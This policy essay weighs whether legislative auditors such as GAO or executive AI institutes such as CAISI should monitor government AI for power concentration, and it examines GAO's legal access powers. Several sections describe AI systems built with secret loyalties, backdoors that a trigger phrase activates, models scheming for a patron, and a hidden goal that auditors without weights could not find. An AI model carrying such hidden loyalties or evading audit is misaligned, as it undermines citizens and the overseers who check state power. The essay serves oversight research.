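# Who should monitor government AI: legislative watchdogs or executive AI institutes?

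## What is to be monitored, and which bodies could do it?

Government AI means the artificial intelligence systems that public bodies buy, build or use, from chatbots that summarise letters to software that helps soldiers choose targets. Most discussion of its oversight concerns errors, bias and waste. A smaller and newer literature examines whether a president, a minister or a handful of officials could use such systems to gain control of the state that nobody else can check. Power-concentration monitoring is the regular collection and publication of evidence on that question. Any monitor needs a host institution to provide staff, money and legal powers. The two main options are executive AI institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which sit inside ministries and test AI models, and legislative support agencies, such as the US Government Accountability Office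 (GAO), whose permanent professional staff supply a legislature with audits, research or advice.

The executive institutes have experience testing models, but they also have a conflict of interest, because monitoring the executive's AI means reporting on their own superiors. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, argue that US officials have every reason to catch a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign power, but much less reason to look for one that favours the officials themselves. Officials also have leverage over the companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI developers, each worth up to $200 million, and the Commerce Department controls export licences for the chips that developers depend on. A company might do what officials want without being told. FAI's *Secret Loyalties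 in Government AI* points out that a developer whose government business depends on an evaluator's verdict will learn what the evaluator likes, so the access that lets officials check a model also lets them shape it.

This argument rests on incentives, and neither version of the piece reports a case in which an executive institute buried a finding or an official asked for a hidden loyalty. The nearest precedent in either version is the Biden White House's pressure on social media platforms to take down posts. Two lower courts treated that pressure as coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them on standing without ruling on the merits. Still, a conflict of interest can justify independent monitoring before any abuse is proven, for the same reason that finance directors don't usually audit their own departments.

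### How AI could concentrate state power

The fullest account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Rulers, even dictators, have long depended on the cooperation of soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, any of whom can refuse, stall or leak. Software that does their jobs removes the need for their consent. Forethought identifies three risk factors based on this.

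One is singular loyalty, where "loyalty" means whose instructions or interests a system is trained to put first. In one of Forethought's scenarios, military officials buy robots to replace soldiers while tension with a rival is rising. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but don't settle which comes first when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. Haste and an ambiguous specification can therefore make a coup possible without anyone planning it in advance. In the civilian version, a popular president deploys AI across the executive branch that prioritizes presidential directives and has only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but the work continues without them.

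This first factor includes the replacement of officials by obedient AI systems, which deserves separate attention because it can happen without any change in the law. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes the checks that would be lost. Civil servants can refuse to break the law without losing their jobs, and they may face prosecution under a later president if they do break it. They can also report wrongdoing, which is how the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib came to light, but developers will by default build government AI to keep secrets.

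The second risk factor is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve the agency that runs it while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought thinks the head of an AI company is a more likely culprit than an official, because the company controls the training and because one compromised generation of models could help build the next. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, distinguishes two forms of secret loyalty. A backdoor, in which a particular phrase triggers harmful behaviour, was already feasible when the report came out in mid-2026. The report judged that models of that date could not yet scheme for a patron across many situations without a trigger, though that might soon change.

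The third is exclusive access. If a few people have much stronger AI than everybody else, they can use it for political strategy, hacking or weapons design, whether or not the state has automated anything. Heads of state could demand such access on national security grounds. A very mild form already exists. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a recent executive order gives parts of the US government privileged access to frontier models, the most capable ones, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A monitor would still want a record of who uses the models during that period and for what.

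Forethought says that all three factors depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. O'Keefe and colleagues hold that many of the trends they fear, such as wider surveillance and automated law enforcement, are possible with existing systems. The two positions are compatible because a sudden coup and a slow erosion of checks require different technology. Forethought also covers slow erosion. Governments have always had more legal powers than staff to use them, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce neglected laws selectively against opponents. A monitor would probably encounter slow erosion first, and it would show up in ordinary administrative records.

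### What a monitor could observe

An inspector can check an AI system's loyalty only indirectly, for example by reading the document that sets out whose instructions take priority, finding out who may edit it, and asking whether anyone has tested the system with an unlawful order. Inspectors can check the other routes in similar ways.

| Route | What to look for | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
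| Systems loyal to one leader | Who may instruct the system or change its instructions; whether the law outranks a superior's order; results of tests with unlawful orders | Contracts, model specifications, test reports |
| Obedient systems in place of officials | Which human approvals an agency has removed; who used to hold them; who can still stop the system | Staffing records, delegations of authority, old and new procedures |
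| Hidden loyalties | Who audited the model, and with what access; whether the model in use is the one they audited; how many critical systems rely on a single developer | Model weights, training data, code history, procurement records |
| Exclusive access | Who can use the strongest models, or versions without safeguards; how much computing power they use; how long others must wait | Access lists, usage logs, agreements with developers |

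Logs are relevant to every row of the table. Forethought recommends that AI projects record how people use their systems, along with each user's role, and review the records afterwards, because some misuse shows only across many sessions. A request to summarise one tax file looks routine, so a reviewer might notice a problem only after seeing five hundred requests about donors to one party. Who keeps the log matters a good deal, because the office under examination could edit or delete a record that it alone holds. Forethought also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, straight after training and storing it in several places. Anyone who later repeats the calculation can tell whether somebody has altered the model, but a matching fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty introduced during training.

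Hidden loyalties are the hardest to find. Dillingham and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the weights and training data. One team could only question the model and failed, and a monitor with an ordinary commercial subscription would be in the same position.

The signs in the table are also consistent with legitimate government. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the Administration for Children and Families, part of the US health department, uses two AI tools to flag job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. A supporter would say that an elected president is entitled to have orders carried out, and that the tools do what a clerk with a checklist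 could do. That may well be right. A monitor could record whether an official still decides after the tool has flagged a grant, and how many agencies have adopted something similar. We can learn very little from a single case, but much more from five years of these records across the whole government.

### How much AI the US government uses

The best public figures come from AI use case inventories, the lists of AI uses that US federal agencies must compile and publish. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, released the combined 2025 list in April 2026. It has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), and the health department submitted the most, 447. Agencies classed 445 entries as "high-impact", meaning that AI is the principal basis for a consequential decision or action.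 Many entries are still plans, with 1,818 in deployment or pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

Growth is harder to measure. Government Executive reports a rise of 105 per cent from a 2024 count of 1,757, whereas Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) starts from a higher 2024 count and reports 69 per cent. Part of the rise in both figures reflects changes in what agencies list. The space agency NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop this was mostly because it began to list research uses. Without NASA, the government would still have added about 1,000 entries. A list of uses also doesn't show how many people use AI. An OMB official said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot.

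The Justice Department listed 188 active uses of AI, and law enforcement accounts for 62 per cent of those it has deployed, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The FBI doubled its AI applications in a year.

Agencies fill in the inventories themselves, sometimes late (the Small Business Administration published its first only in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*), but the inventories' limited scope is a bigger problem here. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies may leave out national security uses. Brookings notes that the inventories also miss AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that the Trump administration launched in early 2025. Forethought cites reports that the military used Anthropic's model Claude in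 the raid on Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro, and in choosing targets in Iran. The Pentagon does have records of its AI work, and auditors reviewed a classified list of over 200 AI-related activities for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). But the public record is thinnest on the armed forces and intelligence services, which are the subject of the gravest concerns in the coup literature.

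Outsiders can monitor some government use of AI without any official's permission. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) measures traces of AI writing in public documents. The signal was near zero in 2021, but by 2026 four of the ten government-related sources in the study, some of them Chinese, showed statistically significant signs of AI assistance. This method can show that an agency writes with AI, but not who instructs the system or which approvals have been removed.

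### The candidate hosts

GAO, the US public auditor, examines federal spending and programmes for Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. Orice Williams Brown has been acting comptroller general since late December 2025, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Conduct Oversight of GAO during Its Leadership Transition* (2026). In 2019 GAO set up a science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*.

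The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked for Congress from 1972 until it closed in the 1990s. Under a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators, it produced about 750 technology assessments and other reports. A technology assessment is a study that describes for legislators what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy options.

In Britain, the National Audit Office (NAO) audits central government's accounts and examines whether departments spend money well. It reports to Parliament, and its head is an officer of the House of Commons.

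Parliamentary science offices are smaller and advisory. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes briefings for members of both Houses. Germany kept its equivalent of OTA. According to Transformer, the German parliament was among the first to publish a study of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT launched.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the US Commerce Department. It has agreements to test models from Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind before release, and older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* cites a Politico report that the parties renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Trump administration's directives.

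The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. The government has exempted it from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can compete for technical staff.

GAO counted ten executive branch oversight and advisory groups with a role in federal AI as of July 2025. Having more overseers does not reduce the conflict of interest if they all belong to the executive branch.

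### Who has proposed a legislative host?

The closest proposal comes from Dillingham and colleagues, who want Congress to set up an independent technical team, in an existing congressional agency or a revived OTA, with statutory authority to test the models that government offices use. The team would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. The Foundation for American Innovation version names GAO, or a new body with similar insulation from the president. Either way, the job is to test whether models put the law above any executive official, which covers the third row of the table and part of the first. Congress wouldn't learn from such tests which approvals an agency had removed, or who was on the access list for the strongest models.

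*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes a more demanding scheme. Congress would name the government functions most open to abuse, perhaps criminal investigation and domestic military deployment, and ban most AI systems from them unless it passed a law approving the particular system. A new Congressional AI Research Office, with separate majority and minority staffs and some shared nonpartisan staff, would study each request for approval. O'Keefe argues that the separation of powers makes it unwise for Congress to depend on CAISI for this information. But the office would work mainly before a system goes into use, and O'Keefe relies on reporting requirements and Congress's general oversight powers after that.

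The remaining proposals are broader or vaguer. Forethought recommends technical capacity in both the executive and the legislature, and wants companies to share sensitive information with legislators from all major parties, but it does not name a body to host this work. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether GAO and the inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, are equipped to oversee executive AI, but do not answer. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that GAO and its sister agencies build AI tools to help Congress oversee agencies in general. Transformer describes calls to rebuild OTA so that it can help legislators write good laws on AI.

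None of these authors gives a legislative body the whole task of continuous, published monitoring across all four rows, and every proposal that names a specific host is American. The case for having GAO or the NAO monitor power concentration has to draw on arguments for related jobs.

### Six tests

Six tests serve to compare the candidates from here on.

- Access is the legal power, and the practical ability, to get the records in the table. Agencies mostly control which records their legislative overseers see, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* observes, so a right on paper may be worth less than it looks.
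- Skill is whether the staff can make sense of what they obtain. Reading a contract and searching a model's weights for a hidden goal are very different jobs.
- Independence has two parts. The monitor needs protection from the executive it examines, and also from the parties in the legislature that pays for it. Appointment, dismissal and budget are the things to look at.
- Speed is the time from a change in government practice to a usable finding. The audit behind GAO's acquisitions report ran for 18 months, from October 2024 to April 2026, and OMB's count of federal AI uses rose by more than two thirds between its 2024 and 2025 editions.
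- Publication is whether the findings reach the public, or at least legislators of more than one party, when the subject is classified or embarrassing.
- Effect is whether anybody changes course as a result. All four agencies that received recommendations in GAO's acquisitions report agreed to them, but GAO had only asked them to collect the lessons of their AI purchases. A finding that a president's aides had removed the human check from a prosecution system would be a much harder one to act on.

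## What is the case for leaving the task to an executive AI institute?

Executive AI institutes already employ people who test frontier models. Searching a model for a hidden loyalty requires that sort of experience, a lot of computing power, and a developer willing to give the testers access. It also requires staff with security clearances if the model is used by an army or an intelligence service. A legislature building its own team would have to recruit from the same small pool as the institutes and the AI companies, and negotiate with the same developers for the same access. Taxpayers would be funding the same capability twice, which may be hard to justify.

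### What the institutes have to offer

The UK AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* reported the government's 2025 announcement that the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and set up a joint team with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI. ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* also lists the National Cyber Security Centre as a partner. A monitor would need access to these same departments, and officials tend to share records more readily with a colleague than with an inspector.

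The institute has also moved closer to the centre of power. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up its parent department and transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other ministries and, under the same changes, leads the adoption of AI across the civil service. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) gives no budget for the institute. In principle, the move helps with access, because the Cabinet Office ought to know which departments are automating what, and the testers now share an employer with the people who hold many of the records a monitor would want.

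NIST's web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the US institute's new name. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) explains that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Most of the institute's work still carries the older name, CAISI. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial models. It concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and develops testing methods with the Pentagon, the homeland security and energy departments and the intelligence agencies. Its own evaluations are unclassified, so it would probably have to rely on those partners to evaluate secret systems.

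Besides initial tests of new models, the three agreements that CAISI signed with developers in May 2026 provide for research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and for assessments after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The later assessments would matter to a monitor because an agency may be running a model that its developer has altered since the first test. CAISI's remit also includes looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in AI from adversary countries. That is very close to the job of finding hidden loyalties, which no legislative support agency has as a standing duty.

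As far as outsiders can tell, CAISI is by far the smaller of the two. NIST's page gives neither a budget nor a headcount, but the Associated Press calls CAISI "tiny" in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

An institute inside government can also get its findings to the prime minister quickly. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the UK institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remains the institute's vice-chair and advises the government's new AI Taskforce on security. On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to warn that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from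 AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) was published the next day, when Burnham also read parts of it to a parliamentary committee. A four-page letter of expert judgement is much quicker to produce than an audit. Even so, the institute's warning reached Parliament in a day, and a public auditor that takes 18 months over a report cannot match that speed.

### Measuring political persuasion

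The best evidence that an executive institute can measure something relevant to political power is a study of persuasion by researchers at the UK institute and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis after seeing the results.

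The researchers compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from the world championships. The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and practise live for hours, and they were offered £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. Most of their advantage seems to come from supplying more information, faster. When the researchers limited an AI to human speeds and message lengths, experts who had received coaching could match it. In the last experiment, AI was about three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

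A party or a head of state with exclusive access to such a system would have a serious advantage in a campaign. The result on speed also suggests that a monitor should count fast, long-winded conversations in the usage logs, since an operation that relied on this advantage would produce them.

But the experiments measure what a model can do to people who have agreed to chat with it in text. Persuading someone to give to a children's charity is different from changing their vote, and the researchers did not need to find out whether any ministry owns a persuasion system or whom it talks to. Officials also had little reason to object to the findings, so the study demonstrates the institute's skill but does not test its independence.

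The AI Security Institute came closer to measuring exclusive access in another study, which compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. Recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This gap is a rough estimate of how long the owners of the best models stay ahead of everyone else, and a monitor could publish it every quarter. But it covers only released models, so it leaves out whatever a government can use during early access.

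### Ministers set the agenda

The institutes' skill helps with monitoring only if someone directs it at the government. In both countries ministers decide what the institutes study, and they have changed it just by making an announcement. Peter Kyle, then the UK secretary of state, shifted the UK institute towards security and crime in 2025. In the US, the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI and adjusted its priorities at the same time, SSTI reported. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan then gave CAISI seventeen tasks, according to Executive Gov.

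A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists CAISI's five areas of focus: the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. None of them concerns how the US government uses AI, and the first two give CAISI an interest in good news about American models. CAISI's remit on backdoors has the same slant, since it includes no matching duty to check American models.

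The British government talks more about inspection, but it has companies in mind. In his speech, Narayan compared the present moment to 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because Parliament's laws against child labour were achieving little. The comparison suits AI developers but works less well for power concentration, where the state would both run the AI systems and employ the inspectors. The four principles that Burnham read from the institute's letter also focus on companies. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister wants independent experts, perhaps working inside the AI companies, to check whether developers are managing risks effectively. He also wants AI to do "what we want", which leaves unclear who "we" are, an important question for anyone worried about singular loyalty. His principles contain no independent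 check on the government's own systems.

### Who can remove the head or stop a report?

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 Collin Burns left as its head within a week of starting. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the episode, cites Washington Post sources who said he had to go because of the administration's dispute with Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Fall gave no public reason, so his departure isn't evidence of pressure. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent leader in November. The comptroller general, by contrast, has a 15-year term.

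CAISI now seems to answer to the White House as well. In November the Associated Press reported, citing unnamed sources, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carries the story, describes CAISI as an independent division of the Commerce Department. Congress would also find an informal arrangement hard to examine, since informal reporting tends to leave few documents.

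The administration also appears to have interfered with publication. In June it told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. By November the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Publication didn't stop immediately or completely, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released on 16 June, but that model came from a foreign competitor, the Chinese company Z.ai.

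A government can have reasonable grounds for withholding a capability report, such as not wanting to reveal which model is best at designing a pathogen. It would struggle to use the same grounds to defend suppressing a finding about its own conduct. But if the reports are right, the order worked without anyone having to prove the danger to an outsider, and the next one could too.

The British record is better. Burnham published an alarming letter within a day, and in front of the committee he credited Rishi Sunak, a prime minister from the rival party, with founding the institute. The institute has therefore kept its standing through a change of governing party, which is a point in favour of leaving the job where it is. But the letter was easy to publish, because it warned about AI companies when Burnham was preparing to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. The Straits Times'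 *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", which supports the prime minister's argument for a global agreement. A letter warning that the Cabinet Office had removed human checks from benefit decisions would be a better test of the institute's independence.

### The framework for early access

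The US government's early access to new models shows how the executive handles information that a monitor would need to oversee exclusive access. The 30-day head start comes from a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

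An episode from the same month makes that plausible. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department, citing national security, imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, and that Anthropic disabled both for every customer. The restrictions lasted until around the end of the month, when the commerce secretary said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. Any developer watching would think hard before refusing a "voluntary" request from the same department. That probably improves CAISI's access to models, but it also means the access depends on the power of CAISI's parent department, and CAISI can't easily question how the department uses that power.

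The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the documents on 7 August and then sued. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, covers the allegation that the framework might hide manipulation and corruption, which remains an allegation. In September the nonprofit narrowed its request to four things:

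- the text of the framework
- the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a related government clearing house for software vulnerabilities
- the documents that identify the "trusted partners"
- the legal authority for both schemes

This is close to what a monitor would request in order to find out who has the strongest models, and on what terms.

On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records (60 pages) in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Officials withheld the framework itself, a seven-page document, under three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which protect classified information, material that other statutes keep secret, and the government's internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release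 Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September.

Some of this secrecy may be justified, since a developer or a foreign government could learn from a description of the tests how to pass them. The same protection seems harder to justify for the government's legal authority or the names of all its partners. Although a nonprofit was refused this information, Congress or its auditors might still obtain it, because they rely on different powers. But for now, the refusal leaves the public with only what the executive chooses to disclose about early access.

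CAISI may not know much more. Officials wrote the October letter on behalf of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, but not NIST, CAISI's parent body. CAISI was also missing from the list of agencies in GOLD EAGLE, according to the Ukrainian account of Fall's resignation, which cites CNBC. A government that finds its own institute inconvenient can give the sensitive work to another office, and an institute with no legal right of access cannot require that office to share it.

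### Has either institute examined its own government?

Neither institute appears to have published a study of how its own government uses AI. Their featured work covers Chinese models, cyberattacks, persuasion, and models that cheat on tests. The UK's AI Security Institute says its purpose is to inform governments about the risks of advanced AI "so they can keep the public safe", which makes governments the intended readers of its reports.

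The US institute, CAISI, comes closest to being an exception. It has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. Under the memorandum, NIST expects CAISI to support the evaluation of AI at the procurement stage for USAi, a platform that offers AI models to federal agencies. This gives CAISI's testers access to models that officials will use, and they could add a test of how the models respond to unlawful orders with little extra work. But they would be examining a product before purchase, and wouldn't see what an agency did with it afterwards.

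A defender of the institutes could answer that nobody has asked them to examine their own governments, and that a minister could quickly change their remit. That is true, but a later minister could just as quickly change it back. A statute would be harder to reverse. In it, Congress or Parliament could give an institute a duty to examine government AI, a head with a fixed term, and a right to publish without permission. That would deal with the worst of the problems above, although the staff would still depend on a ministry for their budget, clearances and promotions. Legislators could instead leave the institutes as they are and borrow their testers for an investigation by an auditor, who would choose the questions and publish the answers.

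## What can the Government Accountability Office legally demand to see?

Almost every federal department must by law give GAO almost any record it asks for, including records about AI. Forcing an unwilling department to comply is much harder, and a judge dismissed GAO's first lawsuit for records. GAO has less power over records held by companies, and the least over those held by intelligence agencies.

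### What the statute covers

GAO's main powers are in the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*. Section 717 directs the comptroller general to evaluate the results of programmes and activities that the government carries out "under existing law". GAO can start an evaluation on its own initiative, and it must do one if either house of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction asks. So the comptroller general could have GAO begin monitoring government AI without a new mandate.

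Section 716 requires agencies to give GAO the information it requests about their duties, powers, activities, organisation and finances, and lets GAO inspect their records to get it. This easily covers contracts, staffing records, delegations of authority and usage logs, which are most of what a power-concentration monitor would want, though it excludes some confidential spending. The executive cannot block a GAO lawsuit for records on the ground that the records are classified. GAO must protect each record as carefully as the agency does, and its staff face the same penalties as agency staff for leaking it. Section 716 does not allow anyone to withhold information from Congress, so a classified finding could still reach legislators.

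The section covers information and records, though, and AI systems don't clearly count as either. If a department has tested its model with unlawful orders, GAO can ask for the results, but it has no explicit right to run such a test itself if nobody else has. It's also unclear whether a model's weights would count as a record.

The law also limits how much an agency can interfere with GAO's reports. Under section 718 of the U.S. Code, GAO may give an agency more than 30 days to comment on part of a draft only if the agency shows that the extra time is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate. An agency can't delay a report by failing to comment. The final report must list any significant changes GAO made because of the agency's comments and explain why it made them. CAISI's reports have no comparable protection.

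### From a refusal to a lawsuit

If an agency doesn't produce a record within a "reasonable time", which the statute leaves undefined, GAO can escalate in five steps:

1. The comptroller general writes to the head of the agency, citing GAO's legal authority and its reason for wanting the record.
2. The agency head has 20 days to reply, and must describe what the agency is withholding and why.
3. If GAO still can't inspect the record, the comptroller general may report the refusal to the president, the budget director, the attorney general, the agency head and Congress.
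4. GAO waits another 20 days.
5. The comptroller general may then sue the agency head in the federal district court in Washington, using a lawyer of GAO's own choosing. If the court orders the agency to produce the record and it disobeys, the judge can punish it for contempt.

The two waiting periods total only about 40 days, but the comptroller general does not have to take the formal steps and may prefer to keep negotiating with an agency that GAO will have to audit again next year.

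GAO cannot bring the lawsuit in three cases. The first is when the president has designated the activities that the record relates to as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The second is when another statute specifically exempts the record from disclosure to GAO. The third is when the president or the budget director certifies, within 20 days of GAO's report, that the record falls under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for internal deliberations or its exemption for law enforcement records, and that disclosing it is reasonably likely to "impair substantially" the government's operations.

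Certification could easily come up in a dispute over AI. Officials have already used the exemption for deliberations to withhold from Protect Democracy the White House's framework for early access to models. To block GAO, though, the president or the budget director would have to make the decision personally, because the statute forbids delegating it, and send Congress a complete explanation. A monitor could report the certification itself, and legislators would learn something just from knowing, for example, that the budget director had stopped Congress's auditors from seeing who was using the government's strongest model.

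Under all three exceptions, GAO cannot sue, but the agency still has a duty to give it information. That duty has some value when officials want to cooperate or fear embarrassment, but very little when they have decided to refuse.

### Walker v. Cheney

A dispute over an energy policy task force chaired by Vice President Dick Cheney tested these powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney*, written while the case was still in progress, two members of the House, Henry Waxman and John Dingell, asked GAO in April 2001 to investigate reports that the task force had met selected people from outside government. GAO requested extensive material, including minutes and notes, but later dropped its demand for those as a courtesy. It still wanted to know who had attended the meetings, whom the members and staff had consulted, when and where they had met, what they had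 discussed and how much it had all cost. A monitor of exclusive access to AI would ask for similar information.

Cheney refused. The comptroller general, David Walker, sent the formal demand on 18 July 2001, reported the refusal on 17 August and sued on 22 February 2002. GAO had never used section 716 to sue part of the executive branch. The White House had let the deadline for certification pass, so certification did not block the suit.

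A president who set up an AI project by executive order and ran it from the White House could easily reuse all of Cheney's arguments about the statute. Cheney argued that section 717 did not apply because the task force, which the president had created by memorandum, was not a programme under "existing law". GAO replied that the phrase meant law of every kind. Cheney also denied that he or the task force was an "agency". GAO further relied on section 712, which covers all matters related to the use of public money, but Cheney read that as permission to audit only the task force's costs. The Congressional Research Service considered both readings of section 717 tenable. It noted that GAO had previously examined similar White House groups, including the president's task force on health care reform, and had reportedly got adequate answers.

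The judge, John Bates, did not settle any of them. On 9 December 2002 he dismissed the case because Walker lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff to have suffered a personal and concrete injury. According to Point of Order (2008), a legal blog, his analysis relied mainly on *Raines v. Byrd*. In that 1997 case, the Supreme Court turned away members of Congress who objected to a law on the president's veto, because they had lost nothing that belonged to them personally. Bates thought the same was true of Walker, who was acting as an agent of Congress. "No court has ever before granted what the comptroller general seeks," he wrote, as quoted in CBS News' *Judge Cans GAO Lawsuit Against Veep*. He also noted that no house or committee of Congress had issued a subpoena for the information or authorised the suit.

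Almost 20 months after the two congressmen's letters, GAO still did not have the records. In February 2003 Walker announced that he would not appeal. The Congressional Research Service, in a second report also titled *Walker v. Cheney*, warned that the decision could significantly reduce GAO's leverage over the executive.

According to a FindLaw column, the ruling's reasoning would defeat a suit against any department, not just one against the vice president, because Bates had based his decision on who was suing. That seems to describe his reasoning correctly, but a district judge's opinion does not bind other judges. Bates might also have been more receptive to a request from Congress itself. In 2008 he ruled that a House committee had standing to sue to enforce subpoenas against President Bush's aides.

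Congress responded to the Cheney case with the GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017, which added a paragraph to section 716. It confirms that the comptroller general may obtain the records GAO needs for its audits, evaluations and investigations, and may sue to get them. Courts must recognise the "continuing force and effect" of that authorisation until Congress repeals it.

This seems to answer Bates's point about authorisation, since Congress has now approved such lawsuits in advance. It may not answer his main objection, because the Constitution requires an injury, and the Supreme Court stated in *Raines* that Congress can't remove that requirement by giving somebody a statutory right to sue. GAO could reply that an agency injures it by withholding a record it has a legal right to see. Courts accept that argument from ordinary people who request documents under the Freedom of Information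 Act. The executive would presumably answer that GAO wants the records on behalf of Congress and has no interest of its own to protect. It's hard to predict who would win, and that uncertainty favours the executive because it already has the records.

### Records that companies hold

When a department rents a model from a company, some of the most useful evidence may be on the company's computers, which GAO has no general power to search. Section 716 lets the comptroller general subpoena a record from a private person or company only if GAO already has a right to it "by law or by agreement". If the company refuses, GAO can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. The standing problem is probably smaller in such a case because the dispute isn't between two branches of government.

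GAO's existing right to see a contractor's records usually comes from the contract. Federal procurement law requires most negotiated contracts above a modest value to include a clause that lets GAO examine the contractor's records and interview its current employees. The clause covers records that directly pertain to the contract and involve transactions under it, and it extends to subcontractors. It doesn't require a company to create or keep records that it wouldn't otherwise have. So if a company routinely deletes its customers' prompts after a day, GAO can't use this clause to make it keep them.

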